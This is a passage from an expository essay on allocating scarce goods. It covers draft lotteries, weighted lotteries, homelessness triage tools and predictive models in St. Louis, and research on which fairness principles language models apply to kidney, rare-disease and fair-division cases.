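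People can't reliably check whether a lottery was fair by looking at its result. Elster cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about sharing 20 marbles at random among five children. Subjects thought the children were more likely to get 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3, in that order, than four each. In fact, the even split is 1.25 times as likely. A draw can also be unfair because the list of names is wrong, even if the drum mixes them well. In Atlantic City, the list for jury service had about 180,000 names for 130,000 eligible people, so nearly 40% of those people had two chances of selection.

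### When drawing lots is reasonable

Elster connects lotteries with situations in which reasons don't settle the choice. The candidates may be equally good. They may have claims that nobody can compare on a common scale, such as a sick parent and a half-finished apprenticeship. Or the facts may be uncertain, sometimes because finding out would take more effort than a better choice would justify. A draft board choosing among thousands of healthy 20-year-olds is likely to face all of these problems.

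Lotteries also protect against manipulation, which can justify them even when good reasons for choosing exist. If men can't improve their odds, they have no reason to enrol in college or marry to avoid the draft. Elster gives the example of the American professional basketball league, which used to let the worst team choose first among new players. This rewarded losing, so the league switched to a lottery among the weakest teams. He adds that a lottery can stop people from planning ahead, so the overall effect may be good or bad. The timing of the draw affects how well people can plan. The Vietnam lottery gave each man one number, and later rules concentrated his risk in a single year, whereas the old system had kept him waiting for seven.

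Given how often these conditions hold, lotteries are surprisingly rare. Elster attributes this to people's dislike of admitting that they have no good reason to choose one option over another: "Rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason." He borrows an example from game theory, in which a military commander sometimes does best by choosing a plan at random, because the enemy can't then predict it. But if the plan fails, a congressional inquiry won't accept a random choice as a justification, so a commander who cares about his career will choose a plan he can defend.

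Officials who allocate places or jobs have a similar incentive. A medical school that rejects an applicant because of a personality test can point to a score, even if the score predicts nothing. But this incentive is not a complete argument for lotteries, because some reluctance to use them comes from a belief that good reasons for choosing exist and that officials should look for them.

### Unequal claims and weighted lotteries

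A plain lottery gives a man with three children and a sick wife the same chance of being drafted as a man with no dependants, even if the first has a stronger claim to stay at home. Exempting him altogether would respect that claim but bring back the incentives and the shift in burden that the lottery was meant to end.

A weighted lottery is a compromise. Suppose the board must send 20 men out of 100, and 40 of the 100 have dependants.

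| Rule | Chance of serving, with dependants | Chance of serving, without dependants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery | 20% | 20% |
| Weighted lottery, half the risk for men with dependants | 12.5% | 25% |
| Exemption for men with dependants | 0% | 33% |

Under the exemption, gaining a dependant cuts a man's risk of being drafted by about 33 percentage points. Under the weighted lottery it cuts that risk by only 12.5 points, so he has less reason to marry or have a child to avoid service, and men without dependants carry less of the burden.

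Institutions have long used such lotteries to distribute goods. Elster reports that orphans, veterans of the Revolutionary War and heads of families got two chances instead of one in Georgia's 1832 land lottery. West German medical schools gave applicants a chance of admission in proportion to their points, much like the Dutch system. In Israel, public housing applicants with many points instead entered lotteries for the best homes, while those with fewer points entered lotteries for the less attractive ones.

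Weights do not fully answer the objection. If one person's claim is three times as strong as another's, a lottery weighted by strength still picks the weaker claim a quarter of the time. Someone also has to set that ratio, which is difficult if people chose a lottery because they couldn't compare the claims. A weighted lottery therefore works best when people agree roughly on which claims are stronger but can't defend a precise ranking.

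### Germany and Denmark in 2026

Germany suspended conscription in 2011. In autumn 2025 its politicians argued about whether to use a lottery if too few people volunteered. German laws of 1874 and 1960 had used lots to set the order of call-up, but the constitution now requires *Wehrgerechtigkeit*, fairness in sharing military service. The parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, set out the dispute in *Losverfahren und Wehrgerechtigkeit* (2025).

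Two lawyers commissioned by Greenpeace argued that this kind of fairness means equal burdens. Equal chances are not enough, in their view, because after the draw one man has to serve while an equally fit neighbour does not. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge writing for the Christian Democrats' parliamentary group, replied that the army could not absorb a whole year group. He thought that a lottery was better than ever wider exemptions, and that it treated people equally because everyone had the same chance. The two sides disagree about whether people must share the service itself or only the risk of having to serve.

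Critics also called the lottery arbitrary. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste reject this, because in German law an arbitrary decision follows an improper criterion, whereas chance does not follow anyone's will. They take more seriously the objection that parliament must decide essential questions about basic rights itself, and so may not be allowed to leave them to chance. In 1981 the Constitutional Court applied similar reasoning to scarce broadcasting slots and told parliament to set the allocation criteria. It is unclear whether that reasoning extends to conscription. If it does, parliament would have to find a criterion even for choosing between equally suitable people, which is close to the ritual that Elster criticises.

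Germany has legislated for the possibility of a conscription lottery but doesn't have one. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Wehrdienstes* (2025), passed on 5 December 2025, does not itself bring back compulsory service, which would require another law. If there were then more suitable conscripts than the army needed, a random procedure could choose among them, but only after all other measures had failed, and parliament would have to legislate for the details. In June 2026 a German lawmaker told the news agency AFP that the country had to decide on conscription by July 2027 at the latest, according to 15min. In November the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, told Deutschlandfunk that recruitment was ahead of the law's target and that conscription was not necessary for now.

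Denmark has a draft lottery, though it rarely needs to use the results. Young people whom the armed forces find fit draw a number at an assessment day around the age of 18. A "free number" protects them from compulsory call-up, while other numbers may lead to service if there are too few volunteers. The Danish Ministry of Defense's *Act amending the Conscription Act, the Defence Personnel Act* (2025) put women and men under the same rules. People with a free number can still volunteer, according to the Danish armed forces' *Aftale om værnepligtstjeneste* (2025). If the forces cancel a volunteer's agreement, the lottery number decides whether that person has to serve.

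According to an official answer to the Danish parliament, volunteers filled 76% of conscript places in 2006 and 99.9% in 2020. The rest were people who had been selected by lot earlier but had not yet served. In August 2026 about 1,600 recruits began a longer, 11-month term. All of them were volunteers, according to B.T.'s *1600 unge møder ind til længere værnepligt første mandag i august* (2026).

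Other countries rely on chance more directly. In Thailand, men who have not volunteered have long drawn red or black cards to find out whether they must serve. When Lithuania brought back conscription in 2015, a computer selected the men at random.

### Adding chance to machine scores

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that institutions should often add chance to allocations based on machine-learned scores. They start from the philosopher John Broome's distinction between claims, which are duties owed to a particular person, and other reasons for choosing someone. In Broome's example, an officer has to send one soldier on a mission that will probably be fatal. One soldier has talents that make success more likely, which is a reason to send her, but she has as strong a claim to be spared as anyone else.

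Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. An indivisible good can't be shared out this way, but a chance of getting it partly satisfies a claim. An institution that always picks the highest scores gives no chance to a person whose claim is only slightly weaker than the winner's. The score is also only an estimate, so a person just below the cut-off may have a stronger claim than one just above it.

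Jain, Creel and Wilson add that if many institutions all favour the same candidates, they never learn how other candidates would have done, and the same people may be refused everywhere. Suppose three institutions use the same score to choose from the same 300 applicants, and each has 100 places. Of the applicants, 60 are clearly strong, 120 are too close to separate and 120 are clearly weaker. Each institution admits the 60 strong applicants and has 40 places left for the middle group. If all three follow the score exactly, the same 40 people from that group get three offers each and the other 80 get none. If each holds its own lottery for those 40 places, on average only about 36 people in the group get no offer.

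The lotteries would not help anyone a biased score had wrongly placed in the weakest group, just as the 1969 draw did nothing about student deferments. They also need a reliable source of random numbers. A language model asked to pick a name "at random" is not one, because such models favour some answers over others.

The main objection is that a lottery will sometimes pass over the person who would benefit more or has the stronger claim, even when the score has identified that person correctly. How much this matters depends on how well the score predicts success within the middle group. If 62% of the group's 40 highest scorers would succeed, compared with 60% of the whole group, each institution loses less than one success by drawing lots. If the figures are 75% and 60%, it loses six, which in a transplant programme could mean six lives. Broome accepts that a large enough benefit can outweigh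 fairness. The case for randomising is therefore stronger for Rotterdam's medical school, where selecting on CVs made little difference to first-year results, than for a liver programme whose score reliably identifies the patients who will die soonest.

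## Homelessness services: what prediction does to a rule based on need

American liver transplant programmes can put the sickest patients first because blood tests show fairly well who is close to death. Homelessness services in the United States follow the same principle with much worse information. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) requires local networks of services to use a standard assessment for everyone who asks for help and to give priority to the most vulnerable. Under this system, known as coordinated entry, the assessment helps determine who gets a subsidised home with a caseworker, who gets temporary help with rent, and who stays in a shelter.

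### A questionnaire that scores vulnerability

HUD left the choice of assessment to local networks. Many chose the VI-SPDAT, which the consultancy OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions released in 2013. By 2015, services in at least 39 states used it (Moses and Oliva 2022, *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward*).

The version for single adults has about 35 questions, and an interviewer needs little training to ask them. They cover where people usually sleep, how long ago they last had stable housing, whether they have been in hospital or jail, whether anyone has attacked them, and whether they share needles or exchange sex for money. Answers that indicate risk add points, up to 17 in the 2015 version. A score of 8 or more pointed towards permanent supportive housing, which combines long-term rental assistance with a caseworker. A score of 4 to 7 pointed towards temporary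 help with rent.

Moses and Oliva credit the questionnaire with making the process fairer, because a household's chances could previously depend largely on which caseworker it got. But a standard process does little for a rule based on need if the score does not measure need. *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* used the records of 1,495 people assessed between 2014 and 2016 and found that scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. A study of the version for young people found that scores did predict returns.

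Returns to homelessness are an imperfect test of the questionnaire, because people with high scores are supposed to get more help. If the help works, they will return less often, and an accurate questionnaire will look like a poor predictor.

The questionnaire may also be racially biased. *Coordinated Entry Systems* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) found, using data from four local networks, that people of colour scored lower on average than white people and that white clients got priority for permanent supportive housing. A difference in averages does not prove bias, since the groups could differ in how vulnerable they are. A better test would compare how Black and white clients with the same score fare without help. Still, the questions themselves give grounds for suspicion, because several are about hospital stays, ambulances and crisis services, and people with less access to care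 can appear healthier than they are.

The answers are also self-reported. Das mentions reports from Los Angeles of people lying to raise their scores. Others may hide drug use or mental illness from an interviewer they don't know, which lowers their scores.

### What communities use instead

In December 2020 OrgCode announced that it would phase out the VI-SPDAT. It mostly blamed the way communities used the tool, since some had relied on the score alone or had not trained their staff properly.

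No national successor took over. Los Angeles spent three years studying how to make its assessments fairer to Black people and other disadvantaged groups, as CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) describes. The Fresno area commissioned a new questionnaire, which Central Valley Health Policy Institute's *Racial Equity Analysis* presents. A network covering part of Oregon developed its own in 2022, and HRAC's *coordinated entry tool assessment* evaluated it.

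Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the VI-SPDAT questionnaire with a predictive model. According to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024), the county's own analysis had found that the questionnaire did not identify the clients at greatest risk. The model uses county records to estimate how likely people are to go to jail, enter a psychiatric hospital or visit emergency rooms frequently over the next year. Clients now have to disclose less, but the model has fewer records on people who have had little contact with public services.

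All these tools try to measure need. Allegheny's model changes how the county estimates it but keeps the principle.

### Predicting the result of each service

A model can also predict how a household would do with each kind of help, so agencies can allocate help by greatest predicted gain. Kube, Das and Fowler (2023) tested this in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, using records of 13,940 households in St. Louis from 2007 to 2014. They counted a household as returning if it asked for help again within two years of leaving the system.

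| First service | Households | Returned within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shelter | 4,431 | 43% |
| Transitional housing (up to two years, with a caseworker) | 2,449 | 34% |
| Rapid rehousing (temporary help with rent) | 844 | 40% |
| Prevention (short-term help for people about to lose their home) | 6,216 | 14% |

These rates do not show which service works best, because each service went to different kinds of household. Prevention looks good partly because its clients still had somewhere to live. Kube and colleagues therefore trained a model on 35 facts about each household, such as age, income and previous calls to the homelessness hotline. The model estimated each household's chance of returning after every service the household was eligible for, including those it had not received.

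An optimiser then reassigned the households that had arrived each week, minimising the sum of their predicted chances of returning after the service each was assigned. Each household got exactly one service, and no service could take more households than it actually took that week.

Over 166 weeks, 2,765 of 10,043 households returned. The model predicted 2,855 returns under the original assignments and 2,611 under the optimised ones. The predicted reduction is therefore 244 households compared with the model's figure for the original assignments, or 154 (5.6%) compared with the actual number of returns.

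The new assignments lowered the predicted risk for 35% of households and raised it for 21%. Kube and colleagues added a constraint that no household's risk could rise by more than five percentage points. Protecting households from larger increases added only 33 predicted returns, bringing the total to 2,644.

On several measures, the neediest households gained most from the new assignments. Households whose risk fell had an average monthly income of $872, compared with $2,009 for those whose risk rose, and had called the hotline more often. They also had fewer children, 0.5 on average compared with 1.4. An agency that gave children special priority might reject the new assignments even though they reduce returns and favour poorer households.

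The study does not show that giving housing help to those who would gain most works better than the current rule based on need, because providers at the time worked largely on a first-come, first-served basis and had not yet adopted vulnerability scores. The estimates could also be wrong if caseworkers knew things about households that were not in the records.

*A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) criticises allocation algorithms for relying on simulated data and for assuming that an optimal allocation exists. The first criticism does not apply to Kube and colleagues, who used real records. The second is stronger, because their solution is optimal only if the goal is to reduce returns. Someone who dies or moves to another city does not call the hotline again, and so would be counted as a success.

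Forecasts can also inform general rules without directly assigning anyone to a service. Kube (2023) proposes averaging them over groups of households, so that a community can see which groups benefit from which service before it sets its priorities.

### The price of serving the neediest first

Nguyen, Das and Garnett (2021) compared the principles directly in *Scarce Societal Resource Allocation and the Price of (Local) Justice*. They used a measure called the price of fairness:

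Price of a rule = total cost under the rule / lowest possible total cost

This measure divides the expected number of households that return under the rule by the lowest number possible. A value of 1 means the rule causes no extra returns, and 1.10 means 10% more returns than necessary.

Suppose three households need help and there is one place in transitional housing. The other two households go to a shelter.

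| Household | Risk of return from shelter | Risk from transitional housing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Malik | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Nash | 30% | 15% | 15 points |

| Rule | Who gets the place | Expected returns | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Lopez | 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 1.75 | 1.17 |
| Best outcome | Nash | 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.15 = 1.65 | 1.10 |
| Greatest gain | Malik | 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 1.50 | 1.00 |

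With only two services, giving transitional housing to those who gain most from it always produces the lowest total of expected returns to homelessness. If everyone went to the shelter, that total would be 1.80. Each place in transitional housing reduces it by the gain of whoever receives the place.

Nguyen and colleagues' version of the greatest-gain rule measures each household's loss as the gap between its result and the best result it could have had. The rule makes the largest loss as small as possible, which can increase the total loss when there are three or more services. For example, it might impose losses of 40 and 30 points on two households to spare another a loss of 45 points.

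They applied the rules to predictions for the 13,940 St. Louis households:

| | Lowest total | Neediest first | Greatest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected returns | 3,682 | 3,774 | 3,692 |
| Price | 1 | 1.025 | 1.003 |
| Highest risk for any household | 93.0% | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| Largest loss compared with a household's best service | 8.0 points | 18.3 points | 7.5 points |

Serving the neediest households first leads to 92 more returns to homelessness than the minimum, while serving those who would gain the most first leads to 10 more. The need rule does lower the highest risk in the population, but only by 3.3 points. Some households would probably become homeless again whichever service they got, as Lopez would in the example.

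The need rule can do much worse in theory. In one hypothetical case, 100 households are matched to 100 services with one place each. One household will certainly return to homelessness unless it gets the best service, which would reduce its risk to 99%. If it gets the worst service, every other household can have a place that brings its risk down to zero. Neediest first gives it the best service, which can leave all the others with a 99% risk too. Expected returns then rise from 1 to 99. Philosophers call this the bottomless pit problem. In simulations with randomly generated risks, Nguyen and colleagues found that the rules increased returns far less than in this extreme case, and that greatest gain usually increased them less than neediest first.

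In St. Louis the need rule leads to about one extra return for every 150 households. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that greatest gain risks abandoning people like Lopez, and a community could reasonably accept the extra returns to avoid that. Counting returns also favours greatest gain, because it gives every avoided return the same value. Someone who thinks the worst-off deserve more weight would value the returns differently. In the example, though, they would have to value a one-point reduction in Lopez's risk more than six times as much as one in Malik's to justify giving Lopez the place.

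### How forecasts and discretion change decisions

An agency may adopt predictions only to measure need more accurately, but the people who see them may start to pursue a different goal. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment on this in *Street-Level AI*. In it, 458 people recruited online each made ten choices about which of two St. Louis households should get transitional housing. In each pair, one household was more vulnerable and the other was likely to do better afterwards.

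Some participants saw only facts about the households, while others also saw whether a model rated each household's risk of return as low, medium or high. In a later task, everyone saw the ratings alone. Of 179 participants who were not told whom to favour, 94 consistently chose the household with the better predicted outcome, 67 consistently chose the more vulnerable one, and 18 followed neither pattern. The outcome-oriented participants were closer to the best-outcome principle than to the greatest-gain principle, though greatest gain was hard to distinguish from the other two principles with only three coarse ratings.

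Participants who had seen predictions before the final task were outcome-oriented much more often (82 of 126) than those who had not (12 of 35). The experimenters assigned exposure at random, so the predictions probably caused the difference, although the group that had not seen them was small. About a third of people seem to put need first until they see forecasts, and then switch to outcomes.

Predictions also made people follow their own principle more consistently. Vulnerability-oriented and outcome-oriented participants made similar choices when they saw only the household facts, but their choices diverged when they also saw risk ratings. If an agency gives caseworkers predictions without a clear rule, each caseworker could therefore become more consistent while disagreeing more with the others.

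The choice between need and best outcome as the principle often changes which household is chosen. When the researchers drew two households at random from the St. Louis records and compared their exact predicted risks, the two principles favoured different households in about 34% of cases. With five households competing for one place, they did so in 63% of cases.

These participants were members of the public, and experienced caseworkers may behave differently. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2024) studied real decisions in *Discretionary Trees*, using St. Louis records from the period when caseworkers had no formula. They trained decision trees with at most four levels of questions to predict which service each household received. One resulting rule predicted transitional housing for households headed by women under 19.

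These simple rules correctly predicted about three quarters of 12,546 assignments. The researchers treated the rest as discretionary. They examined 688 households that received transitional housing when the rules predicted a shelter, and 749 that received a shelter when the rules predicted transitional housing. Both groups were less vulnerable than the other households with the same predicted service, so caseworkers mostly made exceptions where need was less acute.

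The households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing had larger predicted gains than randomly selected households would have had. Those moved down to a shelter were not predicted to lose significantly more than a random selection. Caseworkers had no access to these forecasts, so Pokharel, Das and Fowler conclude that the caseworkers used experience to direct help where it would do more good. In effect, caseworkers largely followed the standard pattern for the most vulnerable households and used something like greatest gain for the rest.

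The result depends on the same records used to train the model of gains. If caseworkers picked people who seemed especially determined, and the records did not capture determination, the model could count the effect of determination as a benefit of transitional housing. Even so, the caseworkers were consistent. A more complex model predicted very well whether people would get transitional housing or a shelter, which would be impossible if the caseworkers had decided arbitrarily.

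HUD tells agencies to put the most vulnerable people first, but it also evaluates agencies partly on how few clients return to homelessness, which gives caseworkers a reason to choose people who are likely to stay housed.

### Language models rank households in St. Louis

Overworked caseworkers might paste case notes into a general language model and ask whom to help first. To test how that might turn out, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues first gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the ten pairs of households from the experiment with 458 people. They repeated each question ten times.

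When given only facts about the households, the models usually gave the same answer each time they saw a particular pair, but followed no clear principle from one pair to the next. Members of the public had behaved similarly. When given only risk predictions, every model became consistent, and all except GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the household with the better predicted outcome. American homelessness policy puts the more vulnerable household first, so most of these models tended to make choices that conflicted with that policy.

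The second test used real questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people whom St. Louis services assessed between 2021 and 2024. The data were confidential, so the researchers ran two small models on their own computers, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs, or roughly 97,000 for the families. An algorithm then ranked households by the comparisons they won, giving more weight to wins against households that won often.

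The researchers ran the whole procedure twice for each model. The table gives the rank correlation between the two runs, which would be 1 if both runs gave the same order.

| Group | Llama, first run against second | DeepSeek, first run against second |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A household ranked near the top in one run could easily be near the bottom in the next, although nothing about it had changed. The rankings also seemed to depend on wording. In one Llama ranking of families, listing "couch-hopping" as the living arrangement had a strong effect, while "couch-surfing", which means much the same thing, had almost none.

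The models' rankings had close to zero correlation (−0.20 to 0.22) with the official scores, which were the VI-SPDAT and a second St. Louis score that measures medical frailty. Given the doubts about the VI-SPDAT, that alone does not show that the models chose the wrong households. The official scores did not predict caseworkers' decisions well either. When a single adult who received intensive housing help is compared with one who did not, guessing would rank the recipient higher 50% of the time. The VI-SPDAT does so about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama and 52% for DeepSeek. For families and young people, no ranking did better than 57%.

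The instability between runs is a more serious problem, because it makes a ranking arbitrary whichever principle is right. The models' size may be part of the cause. Both models came out in 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, and the larger models in the first test mostly gave the same answers from run to run. However, the larger models had an easier task, with only ten pairs and much shorter descriptions.

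The prompt may also explain some of the disagreement with the official scores. The researchers told the model that providers decide according to household need and available resources, then asked which household should get transitional housing. They did not tell it to put the most vulnerable first. They treated each choice as a judgment about which household was more vulnerable, but a model could have chosen a household because it seemed likely to do well. Stating the rule explicitly would better test whether a model can apply an institution's principle, and repeating that test with a stronger model would show whether the ranking is stable enough to use.

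## General language models asked to allocate

The St. Louis experiment tested language models on one kind of decision, but people use the same general model for all kinds. A doctor can ask it which of two patients should get a kidney, and a manager can ask it whom to lay off. If neither states a rule, the answer depends on whatever principle the model picked up in training. Researchers have begun to measure these defaults, mostly with medical cases. None of the studies below gave one model matched questions about organs, university places and layoffs, so the evidence on whether models change their principle with the domain is indirect.

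### Patients who contributed to their own illness

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested whether 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, hold a patient's past behaviour against them. Seven models ran both with and without extended reasoning, which made 19 configurations. Each configuration answered every question ten times as a simulated participant, and the researchers compared the answers with those people gave in an earlier study.

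In the basic case, two patients need the only available kidney, and the one who goes without will probably die within a year. Patient B, unlike Patient A, has drunk heavily, taken drugs, smoked or eaten badly. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated B's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.42 on average, and the models rated it at 4.43. The models rated B's responsibility for the kidney failure itself slightly lower than people did (3.76 against 3.94), though the configurations with extended reasoning almost matched the human figure.

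In a second set of cases, people and models decided who should get the kidney. B had given up the habit, was unlikely to relapse, and could expect to recover as well and live as long as A. The two patients had the same need, likely outcome and gain, so they differed only in B's past. The options were Patient A, Patient B and "Decide Randomly". People chose A 67.6% of the time and B 3.2%. The models chose "Decide Randomly" 82.6% of the time.

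The models also rated deciding by B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Hosseini and colleagues then examined the written reasoning behind 450 further answers from five configurations. In 279 of them, the model rated B highly responsible but still chose at random. In 97% of those cases, the model acknowledged B's responsibility in its reasoning, then gave fairness or equal treatment as grounds for setting it aside. The 97% is a rough figure because it comes from a keyword search, and almost any defence of a random choice will mention fairness.

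Not every model behaved this way. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to A nearly every time, and GPT-5.4-mini gave it to B in about a fifth of trials. In the 450 answers, the leading models randomised 98% of the time and the lightweight ones 72%. Extended reasoning made less difference, raising the rate from 81.5% to 88.0%, and two model families accounted for most of that rise.

Whether B could have known the risks affected the models' answers much more than people's. The models rated B's fault for missing out on the kidney at 3.8 out of 7 when B knew the risks, and at 1.5 when neither B nor most people in B's community knew. They chose A in 24.2% of trials in the first case and 7.5% in the second. People's ratings hardly changed. A model with this default is more lenient towards patients from communities with poor health information, which some hospitals would welcome and others would consider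 irrelevant to present need.

### A kidney study with few coin flips

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They asked nine older models to choose between kidney patients in 14 pairs. When they added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across nearly all the pairs, but the models rarely did.

| | Dickerson and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues |
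|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Twelve, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Differences between the patients | Age, drinking before diagnosis, number of dependants | Past behaviour only |
| Each patient's prospects after the transplant | Left open | Equal |
| Third option | Flip a coin | Decide randomly |
| Other questions about the case | None | Responsibility, fault and fairness |
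| Usual answer | A definite choice | A random choice |

The wording of the third option explains very little of how often models choose it. Hosseini and colleagues tried four wordings on five of their models, which chose the option in 79% of trials with "decide randomly", 74% with "flip a coin" and 78% with "leave it to chance". Only "decline to choose" lowered the rate much, to 59%. Seeing earlier questions in the same conversation matters somewhat more. When the researchers put each question in a separate conversation, random choices fell from 83% to 64%.

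The main difference between the studies is probably the patients. Most pairs in the older study differed in age or dependants, which gave the models a basis for choosing. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models choose readily when patients differ in ways people commonly treat as relevant, and randomise when patients differ only in blame.

That account doesn't cover every pair. In three of the 14, the patients differed only in how much they drank, and the older models still usually picked the lighter drinker. A likely reason is that nothing in the prompt ruled out an effect of drinking on the transplant, so the lighter drinker might have seemed likely to do better. Even the older data give the blame account a little support. When Dickerson and colleagues asked about each pair in isolation, three of the nine models always flipped the coin in at least one of the drinking-only pairs.

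Differences between the models could also explain part of the gap, since only Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies. Running the newer models on the older pairs, with and without a line about equal prospects, would separate the two explanations.

Dickerson and colleagues also compared how people and models weigh competing considerations. They described eight patients who were young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer, and asked for a choice in each of the 28 possible pairs. People tended to put youth above light drinking, but would trade one against the other. Some models made almost no trade-offs. Both DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient whatever the other facts, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the lighter drinker. The old federal layoff rules ranked veteran status above performance just as strictly. If a hospital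 had used one of these models without giving it a rule, its choice of supplier would have determined which principle was applied.

The models' answers also didn't reflect how much people disagreed. Across the 14 original pairs, about 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. A doctor who asked a model the same question several times would get the same answer nearly every time, and could wrongly conclude that people agree on it.

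### Rare diseases and the meaning of justice

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of medical decisions. GPT-4.1 wrote cases based on real data about rare diseases, and 208 remained after reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked a selection of them. Each case offers two defensible actions that promote different values. The values are autonomy (respecting the patient's choice), beneficence (helping the patient), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (sharing scarce resources fairly). Eleven models had to answer A or B without explaining their choice, and the prompt never named the values.

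When justice was one of the two values in a case, the models chose it between 57% (Qwen3-14B) and 70% (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B) of the time. Every model chose justice at a higher rate than the other three values. Guessing would give 50%, so the preference is steady but not overwhelming. No case in the final set put justice against nonmaleficence.

Zhao and colleagues divided justice into four kinds: priority for the neediest, help for people who face barriers to care, equal distribution, and the greatest overall benefit. When the models chose justice, they most often chose equal distribution. The researchers take this as a sign that models respond too little to how ill a patient is.

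However, Zhao and colleagues define equality by whether a very expensive therapy, perhaps $2 million a year, is justifiable when it takes up a disproportionate share of the budget. A model may refuse to fund such a drug to keep shares equal, or because the money might do more good elsewhere, which is closer to the greatest-gain principle. One-letter answers don't distinguish between these reasons. How often equality appeared also depends partly on how many cases were about cost.

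Zhao and colleagues sorted the cases by whether a committee, a medical team or an individual had the final say. The value a model chose was more strongly associated with the type of decision-maker than with which model was answering. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, the association was 0.50 for the decision-maker and 0.07 for the model. In the answers from OpenAI's closed models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did.

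The researchers compared different cases rather than varying the decision-maker within one case, so this pattern does not establish that a model changes its principle to suit the institution. Cases about scarce resources nearly always involve a committee. Among the OpenAI models' answers to cases with a justice option, 324 of 357 were about committee decisions. A model could only choose a value that the case offered, so part of the association between decision-maker and value was built into the cases. Rewriting each case three times, changing only the decision-maker, would show how much of the association remains.

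### Treasure, prizes and relief supplies

Han and colleagues compared models' fairness judgments with people's and varied the setting. In their scenarios, four people divide ten items, and the model is one of the four. In one prompt, pirates share treasure that is worth $241 to the model. Its own share is worth $58 to it, and the other three shares are worth $17, $73 and $93 to it. The model is asked whether its own share is acceptable.

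In fair division theory, an allocation is proportional if everyone gets at least an equal fraction of the total by their own valuation, which for four people is a quarter, or $60.25 in the example. It is envy-free if nobody values another person's share above their own. The model's share meets neither standard. Han and colleagues gave each model the questions that 150 people had answered. When the whole allocation was visible, most models accepted envy-free allocations more often than people did, and accepted allocations that met only weaker standards less often.

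Han and colleagues then replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees, and the treasure with competition prizes or disaster-relief supplies. The models still ranked the standards in much the same order. This is the best evidence so far of a default that stays the same across settings, but the prompts gave the models no facts that could have justified a switch to need, or to merit in the competition. As with the pirates, the prompts gave only the items' dollar value to each person, and they didn't describe the refugees as hungry or injured. The models also judged their own share in these scenarios, whereas an adviser to a hospital or an employer has to judge other people's claims.

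The form of the question mattered more than the setting. Han and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of three models. When a model was shown only its own share and asked whether it was acceptable, it compared the share with a quarter of the total in 75% to 100% of cases. When a model was asked whether it would swap, its reasoning was mostly about its own payoff, unless the allocation was envy-free. An institution that asks a model "Is this acceptable?" may therefore get an answer based on a different principle from one that asks "Should these two people trade places?", even if neither institution chose a principle. Han and colleagues suggest asking the model to report which criterion it used.

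### Stable defaults and unstable answers

If a model answers differently about kidneys and layoffs, it may be applying each domain's rules, or it may be inconsistent. A tester can check by repeating the question and rewording it without changing the facts. A model that follows each domain's principle should give the same answer each time, and a different answer only when a change of domain justifies one.

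Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested how rewording questions affects the answers of three fairly small models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. They wrote four scenarios and asked about each in terms of duties, consequences or character, with three wordings for each approach. They then translated the answers into formal logic and counted how many pairs contradicted each other within the same approach. They emphasize a contradiction rate of up to 78%, which is seven of the nine pairs for one scenario under one approach. The rate across all their results is lower.

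| Scenario | Contradictory pairs out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Lying to a dying mother with dementia about her husband's death | 8 |
| Sharing library funds between busy and small branches | 1 |
| Funding palliative care for children or a screening clinic for adults | 6 |
| Dismissing a remorseful employee who has broken the rules | 4 |

In total, 19 of 108 pairs (18%) conflict. The 78% figure comes from the scenario about lying, which does not involve rationing. The two scenarios about dividing a budget produced very different rates, so models that are consistent about one allocation may not be consistent about another.

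The method may also overcount contradictions. Some wordings ask about opposite actions, such as telling the lie and telling the truth. In one supposed contradiction, both Llama answers were sympathetic to the lie and made the right choice depend on circumstances. They differed mainly in which circumstances they listed.

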